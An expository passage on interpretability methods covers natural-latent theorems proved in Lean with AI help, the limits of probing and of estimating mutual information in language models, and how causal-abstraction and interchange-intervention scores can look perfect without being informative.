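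The ceiling on Jensen–Shannon divergence is a more serious problem for large systems. In the earlier example, two long strings share 1,000 bits, and each shared bit has a 1% chance of being wrong in Y. Measured by KL divergence, the first 1,000 bits of X are a natural latent to within 81 bits, while the best trivial latent has an error of 919 bits. Measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, both errors are almost exactly one bit (own calculation), because a single sample is enough to tell the distributions apart in both cases. Jensen–Shannon divergence made the proof work, but it can't distinguish a good latent from a constant here.

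Lorell did not claim that Jensen–Shannon divergence was the right measure, and wanted a better justification for whichever measure the theory used. One reader defended KL divergence because it measures how much worse the wrong model is at predicting or compressing data. Minds would have a reason to keep this loss small, which matters for a theory about the concepts that minds converge on.

### A constant that holds for systems of any size

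The original conjecture, with KL divergence, remained open, but in January 2026 Harwood and Gillen reported strong numerical evidence for it. They now compared the sum of the three deterministic errors with the sum of the three stochastic ones. For pairs of binary variables, the sum for the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times the sum for the best stochastic one. The conjecture could still fail if this ratio grew as X and Y took more possible values. With three values each, the worst reliable ratio was about 1.79, which showed no sign of growth, but variables with more values were too difficult to search. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two.

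It took seven months. In August 2026, after about a month of experiments with AI models, Lorell published a proof in Lean, a programming language that allows a computer to check every step of a proof. The theorem states that there is a constant C such that, for any two variables with finitely many values, some function of the two has

total deterministic error ≤ C × total stochastic error of any latent.

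Lorell proved this with C = 1771, a constant that does not depend on the number of possible values. The best deterministic latent therefore cannot become arbitrarily worse relative to the best stochastic one as the system grows.

A Lean proof establishes only its formal statement, which may differ from what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, therefore recommends some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. An unusually good test was available in this case, because another researcher had already written a formal version of the conjecture independently and without AI. A short addition to Lorell's files proved that version too, and the proof passed a checker designed to be harder to fool than the standard one.

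Lorell wrote that the proof was unfit for human readers and did not explain where 1771 came from. Others soon improved on it, again with AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable brought the constant down to 698, and a later version of the proof reduced it to 96. A separate Lean proof shows that C must be at least 1.948. Lorell hopes for a value close to this limit, partly because a nearly tight proof would probably give more insight into why the theorem is true.

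These constants are not directly comparable with the 9 in the failed proof, because the 9 applied to each error separately. If each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so with C = 96 the new theorem limits the total deterministic error to 288ε (own calculation).

### Two extensions of the theorem

A later version, also proved in Lean and mostly by OpenAI's GPT-5.6, covers any number of observables. It applies to the strict form of redundancy, in which each observable alone determines the latent, the weaker form, in which the latent can still be determined when any one observable is missing, and everything in between. But its constant depends on the number of observables, so the guarantee depends on the system's size. Grouping the observables into two halves avoids this, because the theorem for two variables applies however large each half is. As before,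 each half must contain enough information to identify the latent.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found that a stronger theorem, which one reader had wanted, is false. That theorem would have kept the errors separate instead of adding them up. It would have required the deterministic latent to be at least as good a mediator as the stochastic one, with a redundancy error at most a constant times larger.

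The counterexample uses two fair coins that disagree 11% of the time. The stochastic latent reveals the first coin 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 99% of the half bit of information that the coins share, and its redundancy errors are zero and 0.005 bits. A constant latent is excluded because its mediation error is the full half bit, slightly more than the stochastic latent's. Every other function of the two coins has redundancy errors that total at least half a bit, 100 times the stochastic latent's total. Making the stochastic latent blank more often increases this ratio without limit.

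The failure depends on an exact comparison. If the deterministic latent is allowed to be a slightly worse mediator, by any fixed amount, a constant becomes acceptable before the ratio can grow without limit. In Lorell's theorem, a constant is acceptable whenever its total error is low enough. In this example, a constant or a copy of either coin satisfies the theorem, so it guarantees nothing beyond the trivial latents.

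### When a constant factor is informative

The same can happen in any system where the bound is too loose. A constant and the two copy latents each have only one nonzero error, so the best of the three has a total error equal to the trivial baseline, min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)]. Lorell's theorem guarantees something better only if

total stochastic error < trivial baseline / C.

The stochastic error has to be below 0.06% of the trivial baseline when C = 1771, and below about 1% when C = 96. If C were 2, close to the lowest possible value, an error below 50% would be enough (own calculations, as are all the figures in the rest of this section).

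For two fair coins that disagree 11% of the time, the trivial baseline is half a bit. With C = 1771, the theorem is informative only for a stochastic latent with a total error below about 0.0003 bits. No such latent can exist, because the theorem would then guarantee a deterministic latent better than a constant or a copy, and no function of the two coins is better. The searches by Harwood and Gillen suggest that the lowest possible stochastic error is at least 0.27 bits. A smaller constant would not help, since no true theorem can guarantee a nontrivial latent for these coins.

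Two strings that share exactly k = 1,000 bits and are otherwise independent have a trivial baseline of 1,000 bits. With C = 1771, the stochastic error must be below about 0.56 bits for the theorem to improve on that baseline. The shared bits meet this condition because their error is zero. But if each shared bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, the first 1,000 bits of X have a total error of 81 bits. Multiplying by 96 gives a bound of almost 7,800 bits, far above the trivial baseline, which is now 919. An excellent deterministic latent still exists, but the theorem's bound is too loose to show it.

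Longer strings with the same rate of mistakes would not change this. Size makes no difference if ε grows in proportion to the trivial baseline, as it does when a system consists of many independent copies of the same part. A larger system helps only if its trivial baseline grows faster than ε.

For example, suppose Carol adds a third batch of 1,000 flips of her coin. Given the results of any one batch, the other two share only about 0.21 bits, down from 3.9. The third batch is therefore a stochastic natural latent over the first two, with three errors of 0.21 bits each and a total error of 0.62 bits. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell suggested looking for such triples, in which each variable mediates between the other two, to find stochastic latents in real data.

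With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 60 bits. Using a constant as the latent gives an error of 3.9 bits, and using the coin's bias in steps of 0.1 gives a total error of about 1.6 bits. The theorem would be informative about this coin only if C were below about 6.

As the batches grow, the stochastic error stays at 0.62 bits, while the information shared by the first two batches increases by half a bit each time their size doubles. The theorem must therefore become informative once the batches are large enough. The table shows when this happens for the coin, and how small the total stochastic error has to be for the strings without mistakes.

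| Constant C | Total error needed for the strings (bits) | Flips needed in each batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | 0.56 | about 10⁶⁶⁴ |
| 698 | 1.4 | about 10²⁶² |
| 96 | 10 | about 10³⁷ |
| 2 | 500 | a few dozen |

Anyone who wants a deterministic latent for a real dataset is therefore better off searching for one directly and comparing it with the trivial baseline. Lorell's proof offers little help with the search because it does not give an explicit construction, which Lorell still hopes to find.

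## Mutual information and probing: bounds that any network can meet

Searching for an unknown latent is hard, so researchers usually start from a property they can name, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and ask whether a neural network's activations contain it. The standard method is probing. Researchers run labeled sentences through the network, record the activations at some layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations alone. If the probe does well on new sentences, they conclude that the network represents the property.

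*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) defines the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information I(T;R), the number of bits that the activations R provide about the property T. The paper then shows that we can learn almost nothing about the network from I(T;R), although mutual information looks like a natural way to make the conclusion above precise.

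### Why every network gets the same score

The argument assumes that different sentences always produce different activations. If so, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence S from its activations R, so R provides at least as much information about the grammatical property T as S does. R cannot provide more, because the network computes R from S, and processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar. So I(T;R) = I(T;S) for every layer and for networks of any size or quality.

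In 2020 this assumption was only plausible, but *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved it for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. If the initial weights are random, any two different prompts produce different final activations with probability 1, and any finite amount of training by gradient descent preserves this. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, which computers only approximate, but about 5 billion comparisons between the activations of real prompts found no matches. Nikolaou and colleagues also reconstructed 20-token prompts exactly from the activations at one layer of GPT-2, in 28 seconds on average.

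The theorem also covers untrained networks, so even a baseline network with random weights reaches the maximum. Something similar probably explains why a simple classifier could predict the tone of film reviews from a BERT with random weights.

Real probes learn from limited data, so they give only a lower bound on the mutual information. In Basque, Pimentel and colleagues' best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech. A probe on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, left only 0.29 bits. BERT's true value cannot be higher than fastText's, because BERT's activations determine the word. A probe's score therefore depends on how easy the property is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to define this ease rigorously.

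### Subtracting what a probe can memorize

A year earlier, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a practical check. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random part-of-speech label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can predict these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

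| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real labels, but the largest could have reached a similar score on labels that have nothing to do with grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognize in the first layer.

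Memorization probably becomes a bigger problem as networks get wider. A linear probe for 45 labels has 45,000 weights if it reads 1,000 activations and 450,000 if it reads 10,000 (own calculation).

Pimentel and colleagues object that memorizing words is part of knowing a language, and that a probe that memorizes them still extracts information in the activations. They are right about mutual information, but their argument does not make high accuracy better evidence about a particular network. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise by measuring how compactly a probe can describe the labels. According to its results, researchers using this measure do not need to tune the probe's size to make it selective.

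A control is useful only if a bad probe could fail it. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles the labels across examples and reports that accuracy on a three-way task falls to 33%, from 69–91% with the real labels. But shuffled labels have no connection to the input, so no probe of any size could predict them better than chance on new examples. This control can therefore reveal a faulty evaluation but not a probe that relies on something trivial.

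*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control. Its probes predict which of a language model's hidden states will lead to success on a task when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

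Another baseline is a classifier that sees only the input text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used such classifiers, with simple features such as short strings of letters or words, to recheck some well-known findings. In one earlier study, probes trained on the activations of Llama-2-Chat predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg's text classifier reached 92% to 98% on the same conversations. The probes' accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model represents its users, though it may still do so.

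Probes for whether a statement is true did better. After training on number comparisons, they reached 97% on Spanish–English translations, while the text classifier was at chance. But the text classifier reached at least 97% when Garg tested it on number comparisons, so a high probe score on that task means little.

### Limiting the reader

Pimentel's argument depends on a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this reader with a chosen family V of prediction methods, such as all linear probes. The usable information from X to Y is

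I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any method in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. The loss is the surprisal of the correct answer. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the original text, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But its usable information is close to zero for a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting the message increases the usable information, although no processing can increase the mutual information. Similarly, a network can make a property easier to read from one layer to the next, and a trained network can do this better than a random one.

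The result depends on the choice of V. As the probes in V become more powerful, usable information approaches the input's mutual information with the property, and the networks become indistinguishable again. Researchers face a related problem when they choose an alignment map, the function that matches activations to the variables of a simpler model.

Xu and colleagues also prove that usable information can be estimated from samples if the family V is simple enough. But this guarantee can become vacuous in a wide network. Suppose a linear probe predicts a number between −1 and 1 from 1,000 activations, each typically of size 1. With a million samples, their bound on the error is about 7 nats at 98% confidence, while the usable information here is at most half a nat. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of activations (own calculations).

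Testing a trained probe on new data avoids this problem. The best method in V does at least as well as any particular probe, so a low loss on new data is direct evidence of usable information, however wide the network is.

### What a million samples can certify

A part-of-speech label in English has only about 3.6 bits of entropy, so the difficulty in probing for it is finding the right baseline. The activations can contain far more information in total. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a string of 20 uniformly random tokens has 312 bits of entropy (own calculation), and the activations preserve all of it.

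McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can certify such large amounts from samples alone. Their theorem covers any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. With probability at least 96%, such a method returns no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats, however large the true value is. For a million samples, this is about 47 bits (own calculation).

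The theorem is related to the birthday paradox. Suppose X is a string of 1,000 random bits and Y is a copy of it, so they share 1,000 bits. If X instead always comes from a fixed list of 10¹⁴ such strings, X and Y share only about 47 bits. A million samples from the list would include a repeated string only about 0.5% of the time, so the two cases look the same (own calculations). A method that must be correct for the list therefore cannot give a value above about 47 bits in either case.

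A lower ceiling of ln N nats applies to methods that treat mutual information as the KL divergence of the joint distribution of X and Y from the distribution they would have if they were independent. McAllester and Stratos show that this ceiling holds even for someone who knows the joint distribution exactly but has only N samples from the independent distribution. A million samples can therefore certify at most about 20 bits, however many the activations carry.

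The proof replaces a fraction 1/N of the independent distribution with the joint one. Every outcome is then at least 1/N as likely under the altered distribution as under the joint one, so the divergence of the joint distribution from the altered one is at most ln N. But N samples from the altered distribution have at least a one in four chance of containing nothing from the added part, so a method that reported a value above ln N for the original distribution would too often be wrong about the altered one. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for methods that have only samples from both distributions.

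Collecting more data hardly helps, because both ceilings grow only with the logarithm of N. Even under the higher one, certifying 1,000 bits would take about 10¹⁴⁹ samples (own calculation).

The ceilings do not apply when the experimenter knows the distribution of the inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed prompts from GPT-2's activations, and about ten of those prompts were random strings of 20 tokens. If every token was equally likely, the experimenters knew that each string had 312 bits of entropy and only had to show that the activations determine the string. Ten perfect reconstructions establish, at 95% confidence, that the activations carry at least 230 of those bits (own calculation).

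### The ceiling in contrastive estimators

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced InfoNCE, a popular way to estimate mutual information with a neural network. The network is given X and N candidates for Y, and has to pick the one that belongs with X. The estimate is log N minus the network's average loss. Since the loss cannot be negative, the estimate can never exceed log N, which is 7 bits for the common choice of N = 128.

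In one of McAllester and Stratos's experiments, the true mutual information was 106 nats, and InfoNCE with 128 candidates returned 4.85 nats, which is ln 128. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports the same effect at a much smaller scale, with an estimate of about 7 bits when the true value was 8.

The activations only need to make 128 inputs easy to tell apart to reach the ceiling, and those of an untrained network may do so too. An estimate near log N is therefore a true lower bound that excludes very little.

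McAllester and Stratos's alternative trains one model to predict X and another to predict X from Y, then subtracts the second loss from the first. It gave 104 nats in the same experiment. It also estimated that English sentences and their German translations share 55 bits, and gave about −3 bits for randomly paired sentences, whose true value is zero.

This method has no guarantee, because its result is too high if the first model misses a pattern in X. In the list example, the result would be 1,000 bits instead of 47 if the model had not learned the list. Usable information can exceed mutual information for the same reason, so the theorem does not bound it.

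*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi et al., 2025) argues that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator and proposes a modified version, which gave the most accurate estimates in the paper's tests. But the theoretical limit remains, and *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) concludes that InfoNCE-type estimators need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the true mutual information. Methods that model the full data distribution do better when the true value is high, but they require complex models even for simple relationships.

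### Recent estimates for language models

Recent studies of language models mostly avoid the ceiling by measuring something smaller than the total information. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) sorts each neuron's activations into eight bins, then compares neurons in pairs. A variable with eight values has an entropy of at most 3 bits, so no pair can share more than that. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) similarly reduces each model's embeddings to a limited set of categories before estimating their information about the input.

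Reducing activations to categories can only lose information, so the exact mutual information between the categories is a valid lower bound on the total, though it may be a very loose one. This mutual information still has to be estimated, usually by counting how often each value occurs, and counting fails when there are too many possible values. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) shows this with 1,000 samples of simulated neurons that are either on or off. The true entropy rises steadily with the number of neurons, but the estimate starts to drop below it at about eight neurons and levels off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

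*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also relies on counting, typically with a correction for limited data. The correction assumes a large sample in which every combination of values is possible. As a check, the study repeats one of its experiments with usable information.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) measures usable information to judge how reliable a model's answers are. It applies the model's own output layer to the activations at each depth, with and without the question. The usable information can fall in one layer and partly recover in a later one. Mutual information with the correct answer cannot recover, because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before.

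## Causal abstraction: how a perfect score can carry no information

A probe shows what someone can read from a network's activations, but the network may never use that information. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Causal abstraction formalizes this idea as a relation between a detailed causal model, such as a neural network, and a simpler one, such as a short algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if changing any of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network.

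Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c. One possible explanation is a two-step algorithm that first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. Researchers suspect that a certain group of neurons holds S. They can test this with an interchange intervention, which combines two inputs called the source and the base:

1. They run the network on the source, (4, 5, 7), and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
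2. They run it on the base, (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations of those neurons with the recorded ones.
3. They make the same change in the algorithm. S is 9 for the source, so the algorithm now outputs 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

If the network also outputs 12, the explanation has passed one test. An output of 6 would suggest that these neurons make no difference, and an output of 16 would suggest that they hold the source's whole total. An output of 13 would suggest that they hold the source's b + c, which is 12, and that the network then adds the base's a. A probe might find S in all four cases. Causal scrubbing, a method for testing circuits, also swaps activations between inputs.

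### Worst cases and averages

An exact abstraction must pass this test for every permitted intervention and every input. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define an error for models that do not:

error = max d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(u′, i′) )

M_L(u, i) is the state of the detailed model on input u after intervention i, and the function τ translates that state into values of the simple model's variables. M_H(u′, i′) is the state the simple model reaches given its own versions of the input and intervention. The error is the largest distance d between the two results, using the translation of inputs that makes the error smallest. It is zero only for an exact abstraction.

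Averaging the error instead of taking its maximum can make it look much smaller. Suppose our network passes every test except when the source begins with 9 and 0, which makes the output too high by 10. The worst-case error is 10. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, and only one of them causes the error, so if all pairs are equally likely, setting S to 9 produces an average error of 1. Averaged over all hundred pairs of digits, the error is only 0.1 (own calculation).

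Beckers and colleagues define the first two kinds of error but not the third. They allow averaging over the ways of carrying out an intervention, because some are too strange to matter. For example, people don't usually set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. But all their definitions take the maximum error over the simple model's interventions, so small errors on some variables cannot offset a large error on another.

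This maximum is infeasible to check in a large model. If each variable has two values, an intervention can leave the variable alone or set it to either value, so n variables allow 3ⁿ interventions. For 100 variables this is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ (own calculation).

A perfect worst-case score can also be uninformative, because a model with a single variable that never changes matches every network perfectly, much as a constant satisfies the redundancy condition for natural latents. Researchers exclude this model by requiring the algorithm to give the network's actual answers. The score also depends on the distance measure. Beckers and colleagues leave that choice to the researcher, who may give little or no weight to variables of no interest.

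### Errors in stacked abstractions

Researchers who simplify a network in stages would like to add up the errors from each stage. Beckers and colleagues show that the sum can require an extra factor. Suppose an algorithm exactly abstracts an idealized network, and the real network's activations differ from the idealized ones by at most α. The algorithm's error for the real network is then at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ magnifies a difference. In a neural network, k could be very large because a tiny change in the activations sometimes changes the answer.

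Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that the total KL divergence can also exceed the sum of the divergences at each stage. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the second removes that of the other. With both air conditioners at their highest setting, the first step has a divergence of 0.22 nats and the second 0.39, which sum to 0.61. The divergence between the original and the final model is 1.52 nats. The original model gives a 39% chance that the temperature is above its lowest level, while the final model gives about 1% (own calculation). Rischel and Weichwald prove that the two steps can have arbitrarily small divergences while the total is arbitrarily large.

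They therefore use the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the distance that Lorell used to repair the resampling step. If two steps have errors e and e′, the combined error is at most e + e′. In the example, errors of 0.20 and 0.22 give a combined error of 0.37, within the bound of 0.42. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the same way and takes the worst case over interventions.

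The sum still grows with the number of steps, but the distance cannot exceed about 0.83 in these units. If each step has an error of 0.05, the sum passes this maximum at the 17th step and the bound becomes vacuous (own calculation). In a system with many variables, the maximum can also make a good model hard to distinguish from a useless one, as it did for natural latents.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

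In practice, researchers sample pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the percentage of interventions after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Since a variable is rarely confined to a few neurons, they usually also train an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into new coordinates. To intervene, they apply the map, replace the coordinates assigned to S with those from the source, and apply the map in reverse. The most common method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network fixed and trains the map to make the network's answers match the algorithm's.

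The trivial baseline for IIA is an intervention that changes nothing. In our example, two random inputs have the same value of S 6.7% of the time, so this baseline scores 6.7% (own calculation). In tasks with two possible answers, it often scores about 50%.

An average IIA becomes less informative as the number of variables grows. Suppose an algorithm has 100 variables, and researchers test them one at a time and find an average IIA of 99%. At least three situations fit this result (own calculations):

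- Each variable fails on 1% of input pairs, independently of the others. All 100 variables then work together on only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of pairs. With 1,000 variables, the figure would be 0.004%.
- All the variables fail on the same 1% of pairs, so the whole algorithm works on 99%.
- One variable always fails and the others never do, so the whole algorithm works on no pairs at all.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of IIA, which counts a pair only if the interventions on all the variables succeed. Under this definition, the three situations score 37%, 99% and zero. Reports of IIA for an algorithm with many variables should therefore state which definition was used, and preferably give the score for each variable. This is still necessary with a larger sample, because a variable that researchers rarely test can fail without lowering the average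 much.

### Any network, any algorithm

These problems concern imperfect scores, but a perfect score can be empty too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The error is exactly zero, at least for interventions that use values from actual inputs, as interchange interventions do. The theorem has five assumptions:

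- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them. This is true of text and digital images.
- No layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove this for transformers with random weights, and the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues extends it to trained ones.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it without a tie. This can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but it rarely seems to in practice.
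- The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Larger networks are more likely to meet the last two assumptions, so the theorem applies to more cases as networks grow.

The proof uses the fact that a single real number can encode any amount of information. There are only countably many inputs, so Sutter and colleagues can choose an alignment map in which each coordinate on its own identifies the entire activation vector. The coordinate assigned to S then determines S, but also b + c and everything else about the input.

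An interchange intervention replaces this coordinate with the source's and leaves the others unchanged. The result is a mixture of (4, 5, 7) and (1, 2, 3) that no ordinary input would produce. The map must turn this mixture back into activations, but the network doesn't constrain which ones. The proof uses activations that make the network output 12, as the two-step algorithm requires. To match an algorithm that computes b + c first, one could instead use activations that lead to 13. There are always enough unused activations to give each mixture its own, so the map remains reversible.

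Such a map is effectively a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. It fits two incompatible explanations of the same network equally well, so the fit is not evidence for either.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. The table would need entries for a million pairs of inputs with three digits, and for about 10⁹⁴ pairs with ten-token prompts from GPT-2's vocabulary (own calculations). No real map could store that many entries, so a map that succeeds on typical language tasks must rely on a learnable pattern.

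### Perfect scores in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, the network gets four short lists of numbers and has to answer yes if the first two are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, IIA was much lower in the network's third layer than in its first. With nonlinear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer. The nonlinear maps also reached more than 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

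One algorithm, which copies the whole first list and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed at about 50% even with nonlinear maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for this algorithm on only 1,000 interventions, it scored more than 99% on them. A map trained on 1.28 million never got above 55%, even on the training data. This is what one would expect if the maps were memorizing the interventions and lacked the capacity to memorize the larger set.

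In the other main task, a language model must complete a text with the right name. For example, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar ..." should be followed by "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. Sutter and colleagues tried to align this algorithm with four Pythia language models, which have 31 million to 410 million parameters.

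Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialized models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so they do not even satisfy the theorem's last assumption. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost 100% at every stage, even before training. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other versions of the largest model, they found perfect alignments for most. They suspect the one outright failure occurred because the map was not trained enough.

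A network that has learned nothing can still get a perfect score, because the map was trained on a million interventions and can perform the computation itself.

### Testing on new names

The test sentences in those experiments were new, but they reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that were not in the training data, they could no longer find an alignment for the random network. The trained network still scored 100% with a nonlinear map and reasonably well with a linear one. A map would pass this test if it relied on the network's general method, but not if it had learned something about particular names.

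New inputs can thus distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, but they do not always show which algorithm the trained network uses. In another experiment, the network receives three pairs of lists and has to output (P and Q) or (Q and R), where each letter stands for whether the two lists in one pair are equal. It could compute "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately, or it could compute "P or R" and combine the result with Q. Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, one to use each algorithm, then tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives the approximate IIA in the layer they had trained to hold the variables.

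| Method the network uses | Correct algorithm, linear map | Wrong algorithm, linear map | Either algorithm, nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | 100% | 75% | almost 100% |
| Q, "P or R" | 100% | 65% | 100% |

The lists contained random numbers, so nearly every test input was new. The nonlinear maps still gave the wrong algorithm an almost perfect score. They had presumably learned a general rule for converting one method's variables into the other's, which works just as well on new inputs.

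### Linear maps and spurious pathways

The table also shows why most researchers use only linear maps. With a linear map, a single matrix determines the result for every mixture of two inputs, so the results cannot be chosen separately to fit. In the two-name task, the scores of linear maps also followed the network's progress during training much more closely than the scores of nonlinear maps did.

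This restriction makes IIA informative again, but only if the network encodes its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do not, such as a language model that arranges the days of the week in a circle. If a linear map fails, the proposed algorithm may be wrong, or the network may encode the variable non-linearly. A more powerful map might find the variable, but it would also fit algorithms that the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, and used control tasks to help measure how much a probe could memorize.

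Linear maps also have more free parameters in wider networks. Choosing a subspace with half the dimensions of a d-dimensional space takes d²/4 parameters. That is 64 for the small networks with 16 neurons per layer, and about 262,000 for the largest Pythia model in these experiments, which has a width of 1,024 (own calculation).

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that even linear maps can produce high scores for variables that a network does not use. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model does. But a linear map can combine it with the direction that controls the verb, and intervening on the combination makes it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the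 verb is singular or plural.

For example, suppose a masculine and a feminine subject are both singular, and both have a value of −0.3 on the verb direction, where any value above zero produces a plural verb. The map's first coordinate is the gender neuron plus the verb direction, and its second is the gender neuron minus the verb direction. The sum is −1.3 for the masculine base and 0.7 for the feminine source. Replacing the base's sum with the source's while keeping the base's difference at −0.7 changes the verb direction to 0.7, so the model now predicts "are" (own calculation).

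*Parasite Features* proves that this is possible whenever one direction separates the inputs into two compact groups that are far enough apart, and another direction controls the output. A similar theorem with stricter assumptions covers pure rotations. Wider networks plausibly contain more such pairs of directions.

The effect also occurs in real models. In a billion-parameter Pythia model, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates made the subject's gender control the verb. The model does not normally do this, so the result would not mislead anyone.

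A second case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the variable. When a model adds 27 and 64, it might store a "carry the one" variable and use it to raise the tens digit. In an earlier benchmark, rotations failed to locate this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map produced an alignment that could change the tens digit as predicted.

The experimenters then removed the two dimensions the map had selected. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing two random dimensions. The selected dimensions can control the answer, but the model's accuracy hardly seems to depend on them. This is strong evidence against the alignment, but it isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The model might also store the carry in a nonlinear form elsewhere.

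Plotting the two coordinates gives another check. For a variable that the model uses, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, the direction that separates the inputs can line up with the direction that controls the output. In both spurious cases, the two directions were at right angles. These checks can expose a spurious alignment that scores well on IIA, but they require judging whether two directions are causally unrelated in the model. *Parasite Features* gives sufficient conditions for this but no full definition.

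### Finding the inputs an explanation fits

Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tried to make imperfect scores more informative by combining several simple algorithms and letting the input determine which one applies. A network that adds three digits might compute a + b first for some inputs and b + c first for others, so neither algorithm alone would have a high IIA. In tests on versions of GPT-2 trained on toy tasks, the combination described the network more accurately than single algorithms. However, explaining more inputs meant accepting a lower IIA, so a high score is meaningful only alongside the share of inputs it covers. The method also assumes that the researcher has already thought of the right algorithms.

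Li and colleagues start from one algorithm and look for the inputs on which it works. They link two inputs if interventions succeed in both directions, with each input serving once as the source and once as the base. They then search for a large bucket of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict whether new inputs belong to the bucket.

In the main example, a version of GPT-2 computes "(A and B) or C", where each letter is true half the time. An alignment for the final answer, at a position before the end of the prompt, had an IIA of about 78%. In the bucket where the alignment worked, "A and B" was almost always false, so the answer almost always equaled C. The activations therefore seemed to hold C, not the final answer.

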